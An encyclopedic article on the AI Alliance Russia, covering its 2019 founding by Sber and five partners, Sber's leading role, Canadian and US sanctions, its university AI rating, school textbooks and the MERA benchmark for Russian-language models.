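# The AI Alliance Russia: its founding by Sber and five partners in 2019, and its work since

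## Who founded the AI Alliance Russia, and how far does Sber lead it?

The AI Alliance Russia (Альянс в сфере искусственного интеллекта) is an association of large Russian companies that promotes the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in business, education and research. Six organisations agreed to form it in November 2019: Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which now trades as Sber; the internet companies Yandex and Mail.ru Group (renamed VK in 2021); the mobile operator MTS; the oil company Gazprom Neft; and the Russian Direct Investment Fund (RDIF), the country's sovereign wealth fund. They registered it as a legal entity in 2020, and in March 2025 its chairman said it had 17 member companies. The Alliance ranks universities, helps to write school textbooks, hosts a benchmark for Russian-language AI models and maintains a voluntary code of ethics. Sber has been its most visible member from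 the start.

The AI Alliance Russia is separate from the AI Alliance that IBM and Meta launched in 2023. It is also separate from the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body. Russia, China and more than 25 countries signed that organization's founding agreement in July 2026, according to Российская газета's *Более 25 стран договорились о создании организации по сотрудничеству в сфере ИИ* (2026).

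### The six founders

The Russian state controlled three of the alliance's six founders. It held 52% of Sber, according to *The Outsider* (Nocetti, 2020), a study of Russian AI policy for the French Institute of International Relations. RDIF was a state fund, and Gazprom Neft was a subsidiary of the state-controlled gas company Gazprom. The other three founders, Yandex, Mail.ru Group and MTS, were private companies.

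Sber brought computing power. In the week of the announcement, it presented Christofari, a supercomputer it had developed with the American chip company Nvidia. bne IntelliNews' *Sberbank to create AI alliance, launches supercomputer* (2019), citing the Russian business press, ranked the machine first in Russia and seventh in Europe. Sber was already using it for voice recognition and automated customer service, and planned to rent out capacity from that December.

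Gazprom Neft, the only industrial company among the six founders, used AI to look for oil. At the founding conference it said that a "cognitive" prospecting system had already increased production at a field in Yamal, in the Russian Arctic. The next fields were in the Noyabrsk region, where the company estimated that conventional methods had missed a potential 3 million barrels. It wanted to halve the time from starting work on a field to producing the first oil by 2030. These are the company's own figures, reported in TASS's *Gazprom Neft becomes first industrial company in AI alliance*.

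The others brought users, data and money. Yandex ran Russia's main search engine and was testing self-driving cars. Mail.ru Group owned social networks, games and online shops, and was to put the new technology into everyday products, including some for other businesses. MTS had 78 million customers, whose anonymised data it might contribute. RDIF said it had already attracted at least $2 billion from Russian and foreign investors for Russian AI companies, and it would help them expand abroad. EWDN, a news service on Russian technology, reported this division of work, drawing on the business daily Vedomosti.

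### From the decree to a registered association

On 10 October 2019 President Vladimir Putin signed decree 490, *О развитии искусственного интеллекта в Российской Федерации* (2019), which enacted a National Strategy for developing AI to 2030. The strategy helps explain why the Alliance appeared a month later. It describes a world market in which a few leading players were putting up barriers to others, and it warns that Russia would fall behind economically without competitive AI of its own. One of its binding principles is "technological sovereignty", meaning a preference for domestic technology. Another forbids restricting competition between Russian organisations that work on AI. The government had until 15 December to draw up a federal AI project.

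Nocetti reports that Sber's staff had prepared the draft of the National Strategy. Sber's chief executive, Herman Gref, was calling it an AI company instead of a retail bank.

Gref announced the Alliance on 8 November 2019 at AI Journey, Sber's annual AI conference. In TASS's *Russian majors to create AI alliance, says Sberbank CEO*, Gref named the six members and said they would work as a public-private partnership. The Ministry of Economic Development would be in charge of the subject for the government, with Deputy Prime Minister Maxim Akimov as the members' partner. Gref also called the consortium open and invited companies of every size to join. The signing followed at the same conference, according to EWDN on 9 November, the day Putin spoke there.

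The founders at first planned something looser than an association. According to Vedomosti, the Alliance would not be a legal entity. Its members would work out a plan, split the projects between them and set up a company, fund or partnership whenever a project needed one.

The state made firmer arrangements with two of the founders, Sber and RDIF, than with the Alliance itself. The Ministry of Economic Development of the Russian Federation's *Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a notice from December of that year, mentions the Alliance in one sentence, as a body that business had formed. It gives more room to an agreement of intent between the government and Sber, under which Sber would prepare a "roadmap" for the whole field and the government would approve it. RDIF had its own agreement, on attracting investment. A new government subcommittee on AI, created on 23 November,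 had two chairmen, the economy minister and Gref. Sber could therefore take part in state AI policy without going through the Alliance, and its weight inside the Alliance has to be judged with that in mind.

The informal arrangement lasted about a year at most. On 1 December 2020 the Alliance's press release *Конкурс для школьников, тренажеры по искусственному интеллекту, программы для вузов* (2020) reported the first meeting of its council since the Alliance was legally registered as an association. BlackSeaNews' *AI Alliance Russia (Alliance)* gives the registration number as 1207700257643, which confirms that the Alliance was registered in 2020, because the second and third digits of a Russian company number show the year. The council still consisted of the six founders, represented by their heads and senior managers.

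### What the founders wanted, and who paid

At the signing, the members declared commercial aims. They wanted leading positions on world markets, easier adoption of AI by ordinary companies and a say in the rules for driverless transport. The Alliance has never treated national and corporate interests as separate. By the end of 2020 it had turned its aims into the mission statement it still uses: to be the centre of AI development in Russia, and to secure technological leadership for the country and the member companies.

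In 2019 the members said they did not intend to ask for money from the state budget and would instead put their own resources into joint projects and look for private investors. Kirill Bulatov, the Alliance's director in 2020, said that the members funded it and that it took no state money.

That statement may well be accurate, but a contribution from Sber, Gazprom Neft or RDIF still comes from an organisation that the state controls, even if it is not a budget grant. RDIF's $2 billion is no guide to the size of the Alliance's budget, since the fund had raised that money for AI companies. The members' promise does rule out dependence on annual state subsidies.

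Gref announced that the ministry would supervise the Alliance, but the ministry's own notice a month later lists no power over it, such as a seat on its council or approval of its plans. The ministry undertook to coordinate the roadmap, which rested on the agreements with Sber and RDIF.

Later statements from officials suggest a closer tie to the government than the phrase "business has formed an alliance" implies. When five companies joined in 2022, Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko said that the Alliance "was given a very ambitious task", to become Russia's main AI centre. Uralchem, a fertiliser producer and one of the five, published the remark. The goal is in the Alliance's own mission statement, but Chernyshenko described it as an assignment.

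The companies have also influenced lawmakers. The news archive on the Alliance's Russian home page (2024) records a warning in April 2021 that proposed rules for recommendation services, the software that picks what users see in social networks and online shops, would put Russian services at a disadvantage to foreign rivals. In December 2022 the upper house of parliament passed amendments on public-private partnerships in AI that the Alliance had helped to draft. In July 2026 the AI Alliance (2026) claimed a key role in drafting Russia's bill on AI, on the ground that it had presented a single position for business, and added that heads of its member companies sit on a presidential AI body. The Alliance's chairman made the claim in an interview with a Chinese news outlet, and it is plausible given who the members are, but any trade association has an interest in appearing influential.

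### Who has joined since

The first known enlargement came on 24 November 2022, again at AI Journey, when five companies signed a memorandum of accession: Sibur (petrochemicals), Uralchem, Rusagro (food and farming), Severstal (steel) and Samolet (housing development). They are large users of AI rather than technology companies in the usual sense, and they moved the Alliance some way from its origins among internet companies towards heavy industry and farming. All five appear in the member list that Skoltech (2024), a Moscow research university, published in February 2024.

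T-Bank, an online bank that trains its own language models, joined on 20 August 2024. Its announcement listed ten other members "and others" (T-Bank, 2024). MTS was not among the ten but may still have been a member. The Alliance had counted MTS AI, the operator's AI subsidiary, among its members that March, when it signed a declaration on generative AI.

A complete list of members is hard to find. In March 2025 the AI Alliance (2025) quoted its chairman as saying that it included 17 companies. The six founders, the five members that joined in 2022 and T-Bank make twelve. The alliance's current home page shows a row of member logos followed by the words "and others". In July 2026 the AI Alliance (2026) again named Yandex and T-Bank's parent, T-Technologies, as members, but gave no new total.

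Several other companies work with the Alliance closely enough to be mistaken for members. Alfa-Bank hosted one of its meetings in June 2026, and the telecoms company Rostelecom chairs its industry club for information and communications technology. The Alliance's industry clubs are open to organisations outside the association, so chairing one does not show that a company is a member. The clubs brought together more than 100 organisations in early 2025, and by July 2026 there were six clubs, covering finance, farming, transport, telecoms, healthcare and construction.

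Gref invited companies "from major to small ones" to join, but all six of the later members known by name are large companies. Smaller organisations can take part through the clubs or by signing the ethics code.

### How far Sber leads

The first evidence that Sber leads the Alliance comes from its founding. Sber's chief executive announced the Alliance at Sber's conference, weeks after the president had enacted a strategy that Sber had drafted. bne IntelliNews reported in its headline that Sberbank was creating the Alliance.

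Alexander Vedyakhin, first deputy chairman of Sber's executive board, chairs the Alliance's Supervisory Board. He is identified as chairman in T-Bank's August 2024 announcement and in the Alliance's own statements from March 2025 and July 2026. The Supervisory Board appoints the director, so its chairman has power over the staff. This is stronger evidence of Sber's leadership than the first announcement, which might have meant little because someone had to make it.

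Vedyakhin is also the Alliance's public voice. In the summer of 2026 the Alliance's website carried seven items about the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, all based on his remarks. One is about the technical merits of GigaChat, Sber's language model, though in some of the remarks he also praises the models of Yandex and T-Bank at length. In February 2026 the site ran a summary of Sber's research from the previous year, including its papers and patents, as Alliance news. A reader of the site would have trouble telling the bank's communications from the association's.

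Sber also plays a leading part in the Alliance's projects. It proposed the concept of MERA, the Alliance's benchmark for language models, and chairs the commission that oversees the ethics code. It organises the AI Challenge contest for young people, with the Alliance as co-organiser. The Alliance tends to announce new members, rankings and declarations at AI Journey, Sber's conference.

Members other than Sber also hold important posts. Alexander Krainov, director for AI development at Yandex, sits on the Supervisory Board and chairs the Science Council. Artem Petrov of Rusagro's technology arm has also had a seat on the board. In 2020 the founders divided the work fairly evenly. Gazprom Neft led the study of university courses, MTS supervised the work on data, and representatives of all six founders vetted the entries for a library of business uses of AI.

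Even a newcomer, rather than Sber, has set part of the Alliance's agenda. When Uralchem joined in November 2022, its chief executive proposed an agribusiness section within the Alliance. The following July, the Alliance created its farming club, the first of its industry clubs for which it announced a date. Rusagro, which joined on the same day as Uralchem, may also have asked for the club.

The succession of general directors further complicates the question of how far Sber leads the Alliance. Bulatov held the post in 2020. By September 2024 it was held by N. V. Maltseva, who signed the Alliance's data-protection policy, *Политика обработки персональных данных* (2024). On 24 March 2025 the Alliance announced that its Supervisory Board had approved Valeria Vorobyova for the post. She came from the Ministry of Economic Development, where she had headed the Department of Strategic Development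 and Innovation since 2022 and overseen the ministry's work on the National Strategy and the federal AI project. The same department had published the notice of December 2019.

Vorobyova's appointment makes the Alliance look less like a branch of Sber, because the person who runs it day to day made a career in government. But it does not suggest that the Alliance is independent of the state. Vorobyova had managed national AI policy before moving to the association that lobbies on it, and received a certificate of honour from the president in December 2025. The Alliance's report of the award still gave Vorobyova's civil-service rank beside the title of chief executive (AI Alliance, 2025).

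It is unclear how much control Sber has over the Alliance, because neither the Supervisory Board's voting rules nor each member's share of the budget is public. The Alliance's home page has no charter, voting rules or accounts, and its announcements of new members and directors don't mention fees. Sber could be paying most of the bills and deciding most questions, or it could have one vote among seventeen and an energetic chairman. The chairmanship, the conference and the projects make it fair to call Sber the leading member, but they don't show that it can overrule Yandex, Gazprom Neft and the other members when they disagree. No such disagreement has come to light.

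### Sanctions

The United States placed RDIF under blocking sanctions in February 2022 and Sber in April, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In 2019 the founders had counted on RDIF to bring in foreign investors and on Sber's work with Nvidia to build supercomputers, and the sanctions undermined both. Their effect on the Alliance itself is undocumented.

Canada went further and sanctioned the association by name. The Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Special Economic Measures (Russia) Regulations* (2026) lists "AI Alliance Russia" among 53 organisations added on 19 February 2026, together with T-Bank and AFK Sistema, the conglomerate that controls MTS. Anyone in Canada, and any Canadian abroad, may no longer deal in the Alliance's property, do business with it or provide it with goods or services without a permit or an exemption. The Alliance can apply to the foreign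 minister to be removed from the list.

The Canadian government bases its listing of the Alliance on an argument about Russia's AI sector as a whole. It argues that the state centrally controls the industry and uses civilian technology to speed up military innovation, and it places AI organisations among those that "enhance conventional and hybrid military capabilities". In its published statement, it gives no separate reason for listing the Alliance and cites no military project run by the Alliance. The state ties of the Alliance's founders and director are consistent with the claim about central control, but Canada has published no evidence specific to the Alliance for the claim about military innovation.

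By then, the Alliance's international work was focused elsewhere. In March 2025, Vedyakhin spoke about a network of AI alliances with participants from China, India, Brazil and South Africa. Five months after the Canadian listing, he spoke in Shanghai about plans for joint degrees with Chinese partners and about what Russia would do if it lost access to China's best models.

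## What has the Alliance done for education and research?

The Alliance's members are among Russia's largest employers of AI specialists, and one of their first joint projects was a review of what universities were teaching. According to the Alliance's December 2020 press release, the companies, led by Gazprom Neft, went through more than 600 programmes at 80 universities and noted which subjects came up most and least often.

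Programming in Python and R, statistical methods and optimisation came up most often. Four subjects were among the rarest:

- learning from small data sets
- Siamese neural networks, which judge how alike two inputs are
- data buses such as Kafka, which carry streams of data between programs
- ETL, the work of extracting data from one system, converting it and loading it into another

A company needs data buses and ETL before a model can run on its data, though they have little to do with AI theory. Students may therefore have been learning mostly on data that somebody else had prepared. The Alliance gave no percentages, so the size of the gaps is unclear.

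The companies used the study to draft profiles for six jobs: data analyst, data engineer, technical analyst, data architect, AI architect and project manager. Each profile covers more than 30 skills, from basic knowledge to expert level. The Alliance called its proposals a technical specification for universities. It has not announced a second count of courses, so outsiders cannot tell whether universities filled the gaps.

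### How the university rating works

In 2023 the Alliance began grading whole universities. It rates only those that teach AI at bachelor's or "specialist" level (a longer Russian first degree), which excludes Skoltech because it has no bachelor's courses. The Alliance has praised Skoltech's AI teaching in every edition of the ratings and has promised since 2023 to try to include universities like it.

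Experts from the member companies give each criterion between 1 and 5 points for importance. The Alliance's 2026 report lists 18 criteria, worth 43 points in all:

| Group | Criteria and points | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for graduates | Hiring by Alliance companies (5); graduates' pay (5); survey of employers (4); admission to master's courses at Skoltech or the 11 top universities (3); contracts and joint programmes with employers (1) | 41.9% |
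| Relevance of teaching | Papers at A* conferences (4), at A conferences (3), in Q1 journals (3) and in Q2 journals (1); prizes in student contests (2); retrained teachers (2); programmes accredited by the Alliance (1) | 37.2% |
| Educational environment | Entrants' average state exam score (4); an AI course open to all students (1) | 11.6% |
| Partnerships | School AI contests, links with schools and colleges, online courses, entries in the Alliance's casebook on AI in education (1 each) | 9.3% |

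A* and A are the two highest tiers of academic conferences, and Q1 and Q2 are the upper two quarters of journals.

The federal labour service supplies data on graduates' pay in mathematics and computing. The Alliance takes papers from conference websites and from databases such as OpenAlex and Scopus, and it surveys companies and universities for much of the remaining data.

On each criterion, the best university gets 1 and the others get a fraction of that. The Alliance multiplies the fraction by the criterion's share of the 43 points and adds up the results:

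R = 100 × (k₁x₁ + k₂x₂ + … + k₁₈x₁₈)

Here x is the university's fraction on a criterion and k is that criterion's share. Pay has a share of 5/43, or 11.6%. If a university's graduates earn 80% as much as the best-paid graduates, and the Alliance scores pay in proportion, pay adds 0.8 × 11.6 = 9.3 points to a total out of 100.

The Alliance assigns the letters last. Small differences in score could reorder neighbouring universities, so it sorts them into groups and lists each group alphabetically. According to the Alliance's 2023 report, a computer program sets the boundaries by trying every way of dividing the list of scores into a given number of groups. For each division, it calculates the variance, or spread, of the scores within each group, and then the variance of those variances. It looks for the division that keeps both low, so that each group contains similar scores and the groups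 have similar spreads. The published formula doesn't work for a group of one, because it divides by the number of members minus one, which is zero. The highest group has had only one member since 2025, and the Alliance does not explain how it handles this.

The Alliance describes groups A++, A+ and A as the leaders and says all other universities need to improve to some degree. The grades therefore rank Russian universities against each other in a given year rather than certifying that a course meets a fixed standard.

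### The results since 2023

| Edition | Universities | Criteria | Groups | Highest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 180 | 13 | 12 | A+: HSE University, MIPT, ITMO |
| 2024 | 207 | 19 | 12 | A+: HSE University, MIPT, ITMO |
| 2025 | 203 | 19 | 14 | A++: HSE University |
| 2026 | 202 | 18 | 13 | A++: HSE University |

The 2023 count comes from Ulyanovsk State Technical University's *UlSTU entered the TOP 60 universities for training*, and the 2024 count from HSE University. The AI Alliance (2025) gave the figure of 203, from 68 regions. For 2026, the Alliance announced "more than 200" and published a list of 202 names, but Kazan Innovative University gives 193 for the same edition.

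The universities at the top of the ranking have barely changed. HSE University, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology (MIPT) and ITMO University in St Petersburg have led every edition. According to the AI Alliance's *The Country's Top AI Ranking* (2026), the Bauman technical university joined them and Moscow State University in the top five in 2026, while St Petersburg State University dropped from A to B++.

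The nuclear university MEPhI rose two groups in a year, from B to B++, which MEPhI (2026) called the strongest rise of any university. Outsiders can't tell why it rose, because the Alliance doesn't publish scores. A university can request its own data, but MEPhI reported its new grade without any. Its results may have improved, the boundaries between groups may have shifted, or the change of criteria may have helped. Between 2025 and 2026 the Alliance dropped two criteria that had made up 6.7% of the score (a student survey and participation in ministry grants) and added the casebook.

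The loss of the student survey matters because no other criterion recorded students' own opinions. In 2025, more than 12,000 students answered its questions about the atmosphere and comfort of their universities. The rating also does not measure what students have learned. Entrance exam scores reflect which students a university attracts, and graduates' pay depends partly on where they live and how able they were to begin with.

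An institution can also be rated low because data about it is missing. The academy of the FSB, Russia's security service, is one of four institutions in the lowest group of the 2026 rating. A secret service's academy has reasons not to publish papers or advertise its courses, so its grade may reflect secrecy more than poor quality. The Alliance warns that the rating is only as complete as its sources and the survey replies.

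The Alliance's rating scores every university against the best of the same year, so all of them could improve, or all could decline, without any change in the grades. The rating therefore cannot show whether the Alliance's director, Valeria Vorobyova, was right when she said in 2025 that AI education was steadily improving.

### Employers who grade their suppliers

The companies that design the rating also hire the graduates. The Alliance's 2024 report names 13 experts who developed the rating, none of them representing a university. Five are from Sber, three from Gazprom Neft, two from VK, one from Yandex and two from the Alliance's staff.

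There is a decent case for this arrangement. Employers see how graduates cope with real work, which can't be learned from a syllabus, and they have no obvious reason to overrate a university that sends them weak recruits. They also haven't built the rating around their short-term needs alone, since research papers carry 11 of the 43 points.

Still, nine points come directly from the companies' answers, and five of those reward universities whose graduates join Alliance members. On that criterion, a university gets no credit for top students who join a start-up or another firm outside the Alliance. Two more points depend on the university's involvement with the Alliance's casebook and course accreditation. The Alliance advises universities that want a better grade to apply for accreditation, but this can add at most 2.3 points out of 100. Ufa's petroleum university has accredited courses and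 got a C+ in 2026.

A feedback loop worries me less as a matter of bias than of inertia.

A university's grade rises when the companies hire its graduates, and in 2025 the science minister, Valery Falkov, recommended that technology companies use the rating as a guide to hiring. Universities get another three points if their graduates enter master's courses at the universities that led the previous edition of the rating. Both rules favour universities that are already well known.

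The state has also shaped the university ranking's methodology. The Alliance notes that the employer survey and graduates' pay were added as criteria on the president's instructions. SPbPU's *Polytechnic University has strengthened its positions in the Ranking of Universities* (2026) reports that the ministry agreed to the methodology.

According to the AI Alliance, more than 20 universities also discussed the rating's criteria with member companies at Sberbank's corporate university. Yandex's Alexander Krainov said there that it would be wrong to build the rating without the universities' views.

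Top-rated universities have welcomed the employers' role on their own websites. Sergey Roshchin, a vice rector of HSE University, valued the 2025 result above all as "an external assessment by leading employers". ITMO called its own result a "seal of quality" for applicants. A university rated D has little reason to publicize its result, even to object to it, so the other universities' silence is weak evidence that they agree.

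### Schools and contests

The Alliance's work in schools began with small additions to existing subjects. In 2020 its members prepared a grade 5 social studies exercise and a grade 6 geography exercise on how mathematical models forecast the weather. Fifty schools on Sber's learning platform were trying out a module on the basics of AI.

Six years later the Alliance has a full course. Its member companies and the publisher Prosveshchenie wrote three textbooks called *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence*, for grades 5–6, 7–8 and 9. According to the Alliance's home page, the education ministry added them to the federal list of textbooks by Order No. 973, for use from September 2026. The listing allows ordinary schools across the country to choose the books, so it is probably the most far-reaching result of the Alliance's work in education. The Alliance has not said how many schools have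 done so.

When the Alliance announced the books, it presented them as a way to teach pupils about "innovative technologies" and did not mention AI's risks. It is therefore unclear whether 12-year-olds will read about false answers from chatbots, deepfakes or the dangers of more capable systems. This matters more than usual because companies that sell AI helped to write the course.

In December 2020 the Alliance expected more than 10,000 schoolchildren from 50 countries to enter its first international competition. By the following spring the organisers claimed "10,000 participants from 50 countries", according to EWDN's *Russia’s AI Alliance launches training programs, contests and an investment platform*. The two figures are so close that the organisers may have repeated their forecast instead of reporting the actual turnout.

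The AI Challenge is now an annual competition for school and college students, with separate tracks for beginners. In 2025 the winners were 12 teams and 18 individual entrants. Registration for the 2026 round closed on 15 September.

The International Olympiad in Artificial Intelligence, a contest for secondary-school pupils, offers better evidence because the Alliance doesn't judge it. The Alliance and Central University, a private university in Moscow, train the Russian team. Their 2026 camp brought 60 pupils from 23 cities to Sber's campus, where they worked through 12 hard problems and heard 13 lectures from specialists at companies and universities. At the Olympiad in Kazakhstan that August, the team won seven gold medals and one bronze and finished first, ahead of China and Poland. A Russian pupil also won the individual contest. The Alliance says Russia has won all three Olympiads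 held so far.

That is a strong record, but it covers only a handful of exceptional pupils. Russia has long trained schoolchildren for olympiads in mathematics and programming, and without a comparison nobody can tell how much the Alliance's camp added. The medals also don't measure how well ordinary schools teach AI.

### Research

In February 2024 the Alliance set up a Science Council under Krainov. Skoltech reported that the Alliance chose the members from among supervisors whose students had published at major AI conferences, and also considered the supervisors' teaching and public work. The members include Ivan Oseledets, director of the Moscow research institute AIRI; Evgeny Burnaev, who heads Skoltech's Applied AI Center; and Alexey Shpilman of Gazprom Neft. Another member, Alexander Gasnikov, was rector of Innopolis University, which the Alliance grades.

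The council is meant to develop common positions from researchers' views, recommend ways to support research, and connect universities with business. Its members are clearly qualified to do this, but it is hard to tell what they have changed, since the Alliance has publicised no grant or policy that it credits to the council's advice.

In December 2024, the Alliance opened a free database of papers by Russian authors from leading AI conferences and from journals in all four quartiles of the usual ranking. Outsiders could in principle use it to check the part of the university rating that counts papers, which makes up about a quarter of the total score. The Alliance has released no figures on who uses the database.

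The largest research project, AI Horizons, is an attempt to forecast the next ten years of AI. The International AI Alliance Network, the group of national AI associations that the Alliance promotes abroad, organised the project's sessions. The Strategic Agency for Support and Development of AI Research (SAPFIR), a Russian body, provided the method. Together they held 21 group sessions and 32 long interviews. The Alliance says more than 270 researchers from 36 countries took part.

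At the eighth session, held in Samarkand in August 2025, experts first presented papers on their own fields. More than 20 of them then discussed where AI was heading, including when artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a person's, might appear.

The final report covers ten directions of research. The Alliance presented it with the numbers of sessions, interviews and countries, but gave no forecast date for AGI and no conclusion about safety. The numbers show that the organisers consulted widely, but not how far the researchers agreed or whether any government or laboratory has changed its plans as a result.

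## How does the Alliance set standards and test AI models?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers and a scoring rule. Researchers give it to several AI models and compare the results. The comparison can mislead, because the answers may have been in a model's training data, or the tasks may have become so easy that every good model gets nearly full marks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the field, warns that benchmarks "face growing questions about their reliability".

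At AI Journey in November 2023, Alexander Vedyakhin of Sber announced that the Alliance would build a library of benchmarks and reference metrics. The Alliance planned to gather and organise datasets so that a company could compare its model with existing ones and better predict the gains from using it. Vedyakhin spoke mainly of models for particular industries, but the benchmark that appeared that month, MERA (Multimodal Evaluation for Russian-language Architectures), was for general language models. MERA's industry tests came later, with medicine and agriculture as the pilot fields.

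### How MERA tests a model

*MERA* (Fenogenova, Chervyakov and colleagues, 2024) describes the benchmark's first version, which had 21 tasks covering 10 skills, including logic, arithmetic, common sense and programming. The researchers wrote some tasks from scratch and adapted others from English or older Russian benchmarks. One task comes from Russia's school-leaving exam, and another requires the model to judge whether a string of brackets is balanced.

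A small change in the wording of a question can change a model's answer, so the team wrote usually 4 to 12 prompts for each task and distributed them evenly across the questions, one per question. Developers may not change the prompts or the worked examples that come with some tasks.

A developer downloads the questions, runs the model on its own computers and uploads the answers. MERA's software marks them, and the score stays private unless the developer asks to publish it. In that case, experts check the log files and the model's description before the model appears on the public leaderboard. Only the organisers and their experts have the correct answers to the main tasks.

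Hiding the answers stops a model from memorising them, but the developer still has the questions. A dishonest team could solve them by hand or train its model on the team's own solutions. The rules forbid both, and the expert check is meant to catch violations.

MERA includes a human score for comparison with the models. According to MERA's *Human Benchmark* (2023), at least five paid annotators answered each question in most of the new tasks, and the majority answer was taken as the human answer. The team left out of the human score any question on which fewer than three people agreed. This probably raises the human score, since the models had to answer those hard questions too. On a broad knowledge test called MaMuRAMu, people answered questions in only five fields. The team warns against comparing that result with a model's but includes it in the human total.

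In the first paper, the best of 19 models, Mistral, scored 40.0 out of 100, compared with 88.7 for people and 20.5 for random guessing. Sber's own ruGPT-3.5 scored 20.8.

In September 2024 MERA switched to version 1.2.0. The first version's software needed the probabilities that a model gave to pieces of text, which OpenAI did not supply for GPT-4. The new version could test models through their developers' online interfaces, so the main foreign systems could be ranked too. The team also stopped counting four tasks towards the total score and added two with hidden answers. Two of the four had public test sets and well-known English originals. The new version has 23 tasks, of which 15 count towards the total and 8 are "diagnostic" extras.

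### From fifteen scores to a total

The total is the plain average of the 15 main tasks:

T = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₅) / 15

If a task has several metrics, MERA averages them first. For example, Sber's flagship model scored 0.598 and 0.552 on the two metrics for RCB, a test of whether one statement follows from another, so its score for the task is 0.575. The table applies this rule to the figures in MERA's entries for Sber's model, *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), and for a model by the American company Anthropic, *Claude-Opus-4.6* (2026).

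| Task | What it tests | GigaChat-3.1-Ultra | Claude Opus 4.6 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCS | Longest sequence shared by two strings | 0.170 | 0.964 | 0.560 |
| RCB | Whether one statement follows from another | 0.575 | 0.628 | 0.576 |
| USE | School-leaving exam | 0.686 | 0.890 | 0.701 |
| RWSD | What a pronoun refers to | 0.662 | 0.931 | 0.835 |
| PARus | Likelier cause or effect | 0.956 | 0.934 | 0.982 |
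| ruTiE | Following a dialogue | 0.893 | 0.981 | 0.942 |
| MultiQ | Combining facts from several texts | 0.485 | 0.498 | 0.919 |
| CheGeKa | Quiz questions | 0.555 | 0.686 | 0.682 |
| ruModAr | Arithmetic with altered rules | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.999 |
| MaMuRAMu | Knowledge of many subjects | 0.871 | 0.926 | 0.796 |
| ruMultiAr | Arithmetic in several steps | 0.485 | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| ruCodeEval | Short Python exercises | 0.642 | 0.534 | 1.000 |
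| MathLogicQA | Mathematics and logic | 0.800 | 0.998 | 0.990 |
| ruWorldTree | School science | 0.992 | 0.996 | 0.935 |
| ruOpenBookQA | Science facts | 0.938 | 0.980 | 0.870 |
| **Sum** | | **10.679** | **12.933** | **12.785** |
| **Total (sum ÷ 15)** | | **0.712** | **0.862** | **0.852** |

More than half of the gap between the two models comes from two tasks, LCS and ruMultiAr. Both are much easier for a model that can work through the steps before it answers. Both models were told to give only the answer, but the MERA team let Claude use up to 10,000 tokens (pieces of text) to reason first. GigaChat's settings list no such allowance. The MERA team promises uniform conditions for all models, but these two runs differed in their allowance for reasoning.

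Claude's score for programming is suspiciously low. It also came 92nd on a separate set of short Python exercises, which doesn't count towards the total. Yet MERA's *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026) shows that on MERA's code benchmark, the model correctly filled in half of the missing functions in real Python projects, against 35% for GigaChat. That task is harder than the short exercises, so Claude probably failed most of them because the software rejected the form of its answers, rather than for lack of skill.

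### How GigaChat and its rivals rank

The ranking below adds figures from MERA's entries for *GPT-5.4* (2026), *GLM-5.1* (2026), *Qwen3.6-35B-A3B* (2026), *GigaChat 2 Pro* (2025) and *Cotype (preview)* (2024). The models held these places between May and August 2026, on version 1.2.0.

| Model | Developer | Submitted | Total | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | April 2026 | 0.862 | 1 |
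| Human baseline | – | November 2023 | 0.852 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI (US) | April 2026 | 0.821 | 6 |
| GLM-5.1 | Z.ai (China) | April 2026 | 0.804 | 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Alibaba (China) | May 2026 | 0.792 | 9 |
| GigaChat-3.1-Ultra | Sber | March 2026 | 0.712 | 22 |
| GigaChat 2 Pro | Sber | March 2025 | 0.649 | 38 |
| Cotype (preview) | MTS AI | December 2024 | 0.633 | 43 |

The Chinese model Qwen scored higher than Sber's GigaChat-3.1-Ultra on a test of Russian, though it is about a twentieth of the size. Qwen has 35 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and GigaChat-3.1-Ultra has 702 billion.

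When Sber launched GigaChat 2.0 in March 2025, its press service cited the MERA benchmark as evidence that GigaChat 2 Max held a leading position among AI models, according to www1.ru's *Sber Launches GigaChat 2.0* (2025).

### Tests of code, images and reasoning

The MERA team has extended the benchmark beyond text. In *MERA Code*, Chervyakov, Kharitonov and colleagues (2025) presented 11 programming tasks in eight programming languages. For one task, they removed a function from real software projects, asked the model to write it again, and ran each project's own tests on the result. GigaChat 2 Max scored 0.346 overall, close to the 0.377 scored by OpenAI's GPT-4.1. By early 2026 the gap had widened. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.472, while Sber's GigaChat-3.1-Ultra scored 0.361 in a second entry (MERA, *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra*, 2026).

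Another extension has 18 tasks with pictures, sound and video. According to *Multimodal Evaluation of Russian-language Architectures* (2025), the team made 11 of the datasets itself and kept them private, partly to test knowledge of Russian culture and partly to keep them out of training data.

The reasoning leaderboard of July 2026, by contrast, uses open problem sets. MERA's *The AI Alliance has launched an open leaderboard* (2026) describes four of them. T-Bank supplied 310 problems from Russian olympiads, and another set has 724 from an American contest going back to 1983. Old contest problems and their solutions may well have been in the models' training data. The set from the research institute AIRI avoids this risk because a program generates it. In its problems, characters move between rooms up to 128 times, and the model must keep track of them all.

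By then, several models had matched or passed the human score on some of the older text tasks. In September 2026 MERA (2026) responded with Text 2.0, a set of 12 private tests in four categories:

- understanding people, including humour and riddles
- Russian language and culture, from regional words to memes and songs
- skills that AI agents need, such as choosing the right software tool
- reasoning about ambiguous or unfamiliar problems

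Within each category, MERA now combines the three scores with a geometric mean, the cube root of their product. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43, so two good results now do less to offset a bad one.

### Ethics, hate speech and dangerous abilities

Four tasks in version 1.2.0 deal with ethics or harm:

- **ruHateSpeech** tests whether a model recognises attacks on groups of people.
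- **ruDetox** asks for a polite version of an abusive message.
- **ruEthics** compares the model's moral judgements with people's, under five norms such as law and justice.
- **ruHHH** tests whether it prefers honest, helpful and harmless answers.

None of them counts towards the total. Fenogenova and colleagues wrote in the first paper that this is because people disagree on ethical criteria and cultures differ. That's a fair reason to leave out ruEthics, but it is less convincing for hate speech, where the annotators' majority answers matched the key on 98.5% of questions.

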